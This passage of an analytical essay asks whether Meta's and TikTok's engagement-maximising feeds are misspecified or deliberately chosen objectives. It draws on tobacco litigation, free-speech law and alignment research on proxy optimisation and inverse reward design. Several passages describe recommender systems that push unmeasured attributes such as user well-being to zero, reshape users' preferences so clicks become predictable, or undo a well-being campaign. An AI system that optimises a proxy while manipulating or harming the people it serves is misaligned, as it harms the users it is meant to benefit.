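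Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so Kessler did find that the companies purposely misled smokers. Nobody had to prove that they wanted smokers to get cancer. Addiction kept people buying cigarettes, while cancer did nothing for sales. The companies therefore aimed to deceive, used addiction as a means to sales, and accepted disease as a side effect.

The states' cases against Meta followed the same plan, and concealment was central in New Mexico, Tennessee and Oakland. Focusing on concealment helps lawyers because it is easier to compare an internal document with a public statement than to prove what caused a teenager's depression.

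The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the science. By the 1964 Surgeon General's report, the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was overwhelming, and a tobacco executive who denied it was contradicting a known fact. Researchers still disagree about how much social media affects the average teenager. When Mosseri told Congress in 2021 that he didn't believe the research suggested Instagram was addictive, he might have been misreporting what he knew or giving a defensible opinion about weak studies.

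The documents also differ in who wrote them. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yeaman was one of the company's most senior officers and was describing its business, whereas the Instagram employee who called the app a drug was apparently complaining that a senior officer wouldn't listen. That complaint may be damning for the senior officer, but it isn't the same as a confession.

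Tobacco litigation also gave the public far better records. Under their 1998 settlement with 46 states, the cigarette companies had to put millions of internal documents online at their own expense, and historians still use them. If the reports of Meta's auditor stay confidential, outsiders will learn less about how the company sets its future objectives than they learned about its past ones from the lawsuits against it.

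### Free speech and the ranking objective

Meta's free-speech defence covers both what its executives said and what its feeds show. The first part raises a reasonable worry. If an executive can face billions of dollars in penalties for telling senators what he thinks of contested research, other executives will decline to discuss it. Meta also argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected its testimony to Congress. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the states had evidence that Meta had spread the same statements to the wider public, and that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. She left a jury to decide whether the statements were commercial, but the settlement came before a jury could do so.

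The argument about feeds matters more for the objective. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. If so, a court that ordered Meta to stop ranking by engagement would be interfering with its speech. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, regardless of any content standards.

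Meta would get the strongest constitutional protection by describing its ranking of posts as its own editorial judgement, but that would make it hard to describe the results as an accident of the algorithm. If it says instead that the feed just gives people whatever they engage with, the harms sound more like a mistake, but its claim to protection is weaker. Meta can partly avoid this conflict by pointing out that its feeds both predict engagement and demote posts that break its rules. But critics most want to change the prediction of engagement, and the Supreme Court has not said whether that is speech.

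## Can an objective kept after its harm is known still be misspecified?

Researchers in AI alignment study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people actually have, and they can explain precisely how a feed could do harm by accident. Their explanation assumes the designer wants to correct the system. Critics say Meta and TikTok could have corrected theirs but chose not to.

### An incomplete target

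Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a principal who cares about several attributes of the world but can name only some of them in the system's objective. They make three main assumptions:

- The principal always prefers more of each attribute.
- Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The system raises its proxy as far as it can and has no other link to what the principal wants.

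If the system eventually settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its lowest possible level, because the system could trade away any that remained for a higher score. The principal's loss has no limit if two more conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse for her, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

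Their example is a feed whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only the first two, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. The numbers below are illustrative and rounded, and assume that none of the four can fall below zero.

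| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Variety | Well-being | Total value to designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps the designer at first but harms her after the midway point. She ends up worse off than when she started, even though the proxy rises throughout.

The remedy is for the designer to review the results at regular intervals and update the objective to name whichever attributes she would now most like a little more of. At the start those are revenue and engagement quality, because both are scarce, and after the midway point they are variety and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method keeps making small improvements as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to respond. She can also switch the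 system off, or forbid it to affect anything she hasn't named, which is difficult when she can't list those things. On this account, an engagement target that was sensible at launch can become a bad choice a few years later.

Suppose the designer can update the objective but doesn't. The feed follows the same path to the bottom row, and we can't tell from the mathematics why she left the objective unchanged. She may not have looked at the results, or something may have stopped her from acting on them. Or she may never have valued variety and well-being, contrary to the model's assumption. If she cares only about revenue and engagement quality, the bottom row is the best result she could get, and she has specified her objective perfectly.

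The amount of harm doesn't reliably show which explanation is right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can either reach a valuable goal or wait at a stepping stone. Suppose the goal earns 100 points, after which the system needs about 1,000 steps to get back into position. If the designer mistakenly awards 5 points for each step spent on the stepping stone, the system will stay there forever, because waiting earns 5 points a step and repeatedly reaching the goal earns only about 0.1.

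If Zuckerberg is right that time spent on a platform indicates whether people find it valuable, time spent may be a proxy for a further goal. A small, honest error could then do a great deal of damage, so the damage alone doesn't show that a company didn't care. The company's response when somebody offered a correction is better evidence.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a company maximises E − λH, where E is the dollar value of engagement, H is the number of teenagers the product seriously harms each year, and λ (lambda) is the amount of engagement the company would give up to spare one of them. An employee proposes a fix that would reduce E by ΔE and H by ΔH. The fix is worth λΔH − ΔE to the company, so if the company refuses it, λ must be below ΔE/ΔH.

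Suppose the fix costs $10 million a year and protects 1,000 teenagers. A company that refuses it values protecting one teenager at less than $10,000. If the same company accepts another fix that protects 1,000 teenagers for $2 million, λ is between $2,000 and $10,000. If it then refuses a third fix that would protect as many for $1 million, no single λ fits all three decisions, and something besides engagement and harm must have affected them.

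The inference also requires that the executives believed the estimates. Suppose they thought the fix had only a 20% chance of working at all. On average it would then protect 200 teenagers, and refusing it shows only that λ is below $50,000. Allowing for this kind of doubt is generous, since it would excuse nearly any refusal by a company that deliberately stayed uncertain.

But the company can often pay to find out whether the fix works. Suppose a harmless trial costing $1 million would settle the question. For a company with λ at $30,000, a working fix is worth $30 million and costs $10 million, so it gains $20 million. A 20% chance of that gain is worth $4 million, so the company should run the trial. By the same arithmetic, a company that refuses both the fix and the trial must have λ below $15,000. Uncertainty about the fix therefore explains little of the refusal, unless the company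 also feared that a bad result would leak or end up in court, which would raise the trial's real cost above $1 million.

Legal risk can raise or lower the bound on λ. If the fix would save $4 million in expected lawsuits, its net cost is $6 million, and refusing it implies a λ below $6,000. If the lawyers think the fix would look like an admission and add $4 million to the company's liabilities, the bound rises to $14,000. We can infer little about λ from a fix that a company accepts just before a trial, since the legal savings may cover the whole cost.

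The fix protects fewer teenagers if those who dislike it would leave for a rival's app and be harmed there. If 800 of the 1,000 would come to the same harm on the rival's app, the fix protects only 200, and the bound is again $50,000. Only a company that cares about harm wherever it happens can make this allowance, because a company that counts only the harm on its own app would count all 1,000 as protected.

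The forecasts for Instagram's private accounts imply about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented for each teenage user lost. One document gave $350 as the lifetime value of someone who joins Facebook at 13. If each lost user cost Meta that much, refusing private accounts would mean that Meta valued preventing an average unwanted interaction at less than about 27 cents. This figure depends heavily on what counts as one unit of harm. Many of the interactions were probably spam, and if one in 1,000 was a serious sexual approach and the rest did no harm, the bound is about $270 per approach.

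### Harm that is left out, discounted or wanted

A company that never thinks about H makes the same choices as one that considers it carefully and sets λ at zero. A refusal can't distinguish them, so critics need other evidence about which of three situations they are looking at:

- The company has left the harm out. Nobody has chosen a value for λ, because nobody has put H into the calculation.
- The company has weighed the harm and discounted it. λ is zero or positive, but too low to pay for the fix.
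- The company values the harm for itself. λ is negative, and the company would give up some engagement to keep the harm going.

Offering a company a free fix would help show whether it values the harm, discounts it, or has left it out of its objective. A company that values the harm would refuse the fix, while one that discounts the harm would accept it as long as λ was above zero. A company that had left the harm out might do nothing until somebody explained the problem. It would then have to give the harm a weight, even if that weight was zero, so "left out" would no longer be accurate once the right people had been honestly briefed.

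A company may leave distress out of a ranking formula because of a technical limitation, but it is much harder to excuse for ignoring distress when it decides whether to launch a feature.

A negative λ isn't necessary to explain any of the refusals described so far. Even a company that fought to preserve compulsive use could have a λ of zero, because E already includes compulsive minutes.

### Reading an objective as evidence

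In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the objective its designer writes as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind.

Alice, a robot designer, wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only those kinds of terrain, and she forgets that lava exists. When the robot meets lava, nothing in its instructions penalises driving through it. But Alice would have written the same instructions for a map without lava whether or not she minded it, so the robot shouldn't conclude that she doesn't. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way and planned for the worst case were far better at avoiding lava than robots that took the instructions literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when they had to rely on a classifier that sometimes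 mistook lava for the target.

An engagement target that a company set before it knew of any harm to teenagers is like Alice's first set of instructions. It is no evidence at all about λ. Suppose, however, that Alice watches the robot drive into the lava and then issues the same instructions for a new map with lava on it. An Alice who hates lava would probably have changed them. In the formal version, the robot assumes that

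P(stated objective | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour)

where the behaviour is what Alice expects in the environment she has in mind, and β measures how good she is at writing objectives. Once she knows about the lava, that environment includes it.

An outsider might start out 90% sure that a company cares about teenagers' well-being. She thinks that a company that cares, and has learned of the harm, would still renew its target 20% of the time because of inertia or doubt, while an indifferent company would do so 90% of the time. Her confidence should then fall to 67% after one informed renewal, 31% after a second, and 9% after a third. It should fall less after the second and third if the same obstacle explains all three renewals, since the later ones would then add little evidence.

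The method also assumes that the designer is roughly competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematically biased errors for later work, and an executive whose pay rises with engagement may make such errors by finding each reassuring study a little too convincing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of their co-authors, warns in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine that assumed perfect rationality might watch a chess player blunder and conclude that she wanted to lose. So one bad decision about a feed is weak evidence of bad priorities. But if someone showed the player her blunder and offered to let her take it back, and she declined, an observer would have reason to doubt that she was trying to win.

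### Who made the mistake?

Russell argues that social media companies gave their algorithms the wrong objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises for it. People can seldom state their objectives completely, and social media feeds are perhaps his clearest example. He thinks that algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. If so, the feeds change people in a way that no engineer asked for.

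The claim has met with some scepticism. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls it bold and surprising. Russell and colleagues at Berkeley later found that some recommender systems do shape users' preferences, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. They also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that interfere less. This doesn't establish what Instagram's system does to teenagers, but it weakens any argument that treats clicks as proof of what users independently want.

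Russell's diagnosis describes the machine well but is less helpful about an operator who has noticed the problem. He proposes systems that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning from people's behavior, but a company content with its present objective has no reason to install such a system.

Others say the cause is the business model. Rosenstein (2026), in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, says that he helped create Facebook's like button as a way for friends to connect, and that it became a tool for capturing attention because "addiction is more profitable than connection". He calls this economic misalignment. He argues that even if a system does exactly what people ask, they will ask for whatever the economy rewards. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, says that companies pay executives and board members in stock options,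 which gives them the same objective as the corporation they are meant to restrain.

On this view, the misspecification is society's rather than the company's. The public lets companies pursue profit in the hope that this will serve people, but profit leaves out some of what the public hoped for. Meta could then have chosen an engagement objective that also results from society's misspecification. O'Reilly would fix this by treating profit as something a company needs enough of, like petrol on a road trip. But stock options only explain why an executive's λ might be low. They don't show that it is high, and she still makes the decision.

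The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they have different principals in mind. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account everyone it affects. In one example, an operator called Mark builds a model to maximise engagement, learns that it is polarising politics, and "does not change course". They count this as a failure of social alignment, since the system achieved the goal he gave it. In another, Mark builds the same model but is dismayed by what he discovers. They use this example to discuss how direct alignment can fail when an operator does not express his own goals properly.

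The most awkward case is a third Mark, who is dismayed but keeps the objective anyway. He resembles an executive who answers a worrying email with real sympathy and then approves the same target for next year. His dismay is good evidence that he doesn't want the harm, but it doesn't show that the objective misstates his priorities, because a man with a small positive λ would also feel bad about the harm and decline to pay for the fix.

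One answer is that the objective is correct for the company and misspecified for the user, which would settle the question. This is partly right. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) used surveys and feed-sorting exercises to study young American adults on social media. It concluded that platforms could improve the feed by combining engagement ranking with ranking by what people say they want. For those users, an engagement target clearly leaves something out.

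But the reply makes the term useless if taken too far. A factory's production target would be misspecified for everyone downwind, although the factory never claimed to act for them. Users have a better claim to be principals, because the companies tell them that the feed is for their benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the principal to be a user, a designer or a company. In practice only the company can update the objective, which is presumably why *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) calls for more thought about who takes part in setting a recommender's social goals. We can say that a feed fails its users however long the company has known about the harm, but calling the objective a mistake implies that somebody who could correct it would want to.

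This also limits how a company can defend itself. If users' well-being is one of its goals, its objective omits something the company wants, and the company owes an explanation for not correcting it. If well-being isn't one of its goals, the company has made no error, but it shouldn't have told parents that well-being was a goal.

### Inertia, competition and the missing metric

Inertia can plausibly explain a short delay. Facebook's staff revised their ranking weights about every six months, so inertia might explain one or two missed revisions, but not several years of them. It also can't explain a refusal that followed a detailed proposal and a meeting.

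Competition is a better explanation, but citing it usually means conceding that the objective was chosen. The News' *Inside TikTok-Meta algorithm war* (2026), relaying a BBC investigation, reports that a Meta engineer said senior managers had told him to allow more harmful content in users' feeds so that the company could compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, a senior researcher at Meta, said that Instagram launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. According to a paper he shared, the rate of bullying and harassment was 75% higher on Reels than in the main feed. Meta denied the claims. If the engineer is right, his managers knowingly accepted more harm in return for engagement because of TikTok's growth.

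Competition can still stop a company that cares about teenagers from protecting them. Suppose each of two companies would lose $10 million by adopting a fix alone, because teenagers would switch to the other, but only $2 million if both adopted it. If the fix protects 1,000 teenagers, a company with λ at $5,000 values that protection at $5 million. It won't adopt the fix alone, but it should welcome a law that binds both companies. Critics can therefore test the competition defence by checking whether a company supported such laws or lobbied against them. Meta's settlement, under which its limits on teenagers tighten if its rivals accept similar ones, is weaker evidence, because even a company that cared nothing for teenagers would want its rivals bound once it was bound itself.

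The defence with the most support from researchers is that companies lack a better metric. Stray and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, call long-term well-being a major open problem. A company would have to define it, measure it in a running product, and optimise for results that arrive months or years later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) still describes the problem as open. Platforms have moved from counting clicks to optimising for "long-term value", but they mostly measure that value by whether people keep coming back, which compulsive users also do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to psychology, since recommenders are built to predict clicks as a way of learning what people prefer, and people can click mindlessly.

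A change meant to help users can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a digital well-being campaign. The recommender appears to have learned from users' responses and changed what it showed them, which reversed the campaign's intended effect. The researchers leave open how this affected users' welfare. An executive may therefore be right to doubt an employee's forecast of ΔH, but that doubt is a better reason to test a fix than to drop it.

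Researchers can already rank feeds by something other than engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users filled in a questionnaire about their values, and a model reordered their feeds to match. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds feeds from what users say they want to see. It also cites an experiment in which moving antidemocratic posts down the feed reduced hostility between partisans without spoiling users' experience. In *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the organisers, including one from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, write that clicks and engagement "no longer capture what truly matters to humans".

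*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) suggests checking whether a recommendation leaves the user better off than her next-best alternative. The proposal is meant for recommending places to go, but it would suit late-night scrolling particularly well, because a teenager's next-best alternative at 2 a.m. is usually sleep, and few videos would leave her better off than sleeping.

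This research is young, and a feed that people say they prefer may not make them any happier. Replacing the ranking could also reduce engagement. *Bonsai* notes that, as of November 2021, users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed received about 38% fewer impressions a day. If a fix reduces engagement that much and its benefit is uncertain, even a company with a fairly high λ might refuse it. The metric defence is therefore serious for the ranking objective itself.

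The argument that harm is hard to measure is much weaker for particular features. A company can stop sending notifications at midnight, and so limit its system's effect on sleep, without measuring sleep or having a validated measure of adolescent well-being. This is roughly what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mean by restricting a system's effects on attributes it doesn't measure. Platforms also don't normally wait for a perfect metric. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell found that companies adjust their recommenders by naming an outcome they care about, picking a measurable stand-in for it and changing the ranking accordingly. Facebook did this with "meaningful social interactions" in little more than a month.

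### Five criteria for a chosen objective

These arguments suggest five things that critics should establish before they call an objective chosen:

- **Knowledge.** The people deciding had good evidence that the objective, or a feature serving it, was causing the harm. Before that point, keeping the objective is no evidence about their priorities. If they turned down a cheap and safe way to find out, their uncertainty excuses them less.
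- **Control.** They could change the objective themselves, without needing anyone else's consent.
- **A feasible alternative.** Somebody had identified a change that would probably reduce the harm at a cost the company could bear. The alternative can be imperfect, since the objective it would replace is imperfect too.
- **Time to act.** At least one normal planning cycle had passed, with extra time for a trial if the company needed one. Updating works as a remedy only if people can respond before the system has moved on.
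- **The reason for refusal.** They turned the alternative down mainly because of what it would cost in engagement, growth or revenue. Sincere doubt about the evidence, a conflict with privacy or a real trap set by competitors would each suggest something different about λ.

If knowledge, control or an alternative is missing, "misspecified" can still be the right word, even years after the first warning. If only time is missing, the company hasn't yet decided. When all four conditions hold, the company could have acted, and its reason for refusing shows whether its priorities stopped it. If nobody recorded a reason, outsiders have to estimate λ from a series of decisions. Outsiders also have to apply the criteria to each harm separately, since a company might have had an easy alternative to late-night notifications but none to its ranking system.

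A company can meet all five conditions and still wish the harm would stop, and it may even have decided correctly. Any company with a finite λ will refuse some fix that would have protected somebody. If Meta had turned down only fixes that cost more than $10 million for each teenager protected, its objective would still be chosen, but few people would blame it. Critics who have shown that a company chose its objective still have to argue that it gave the harm too little weight.
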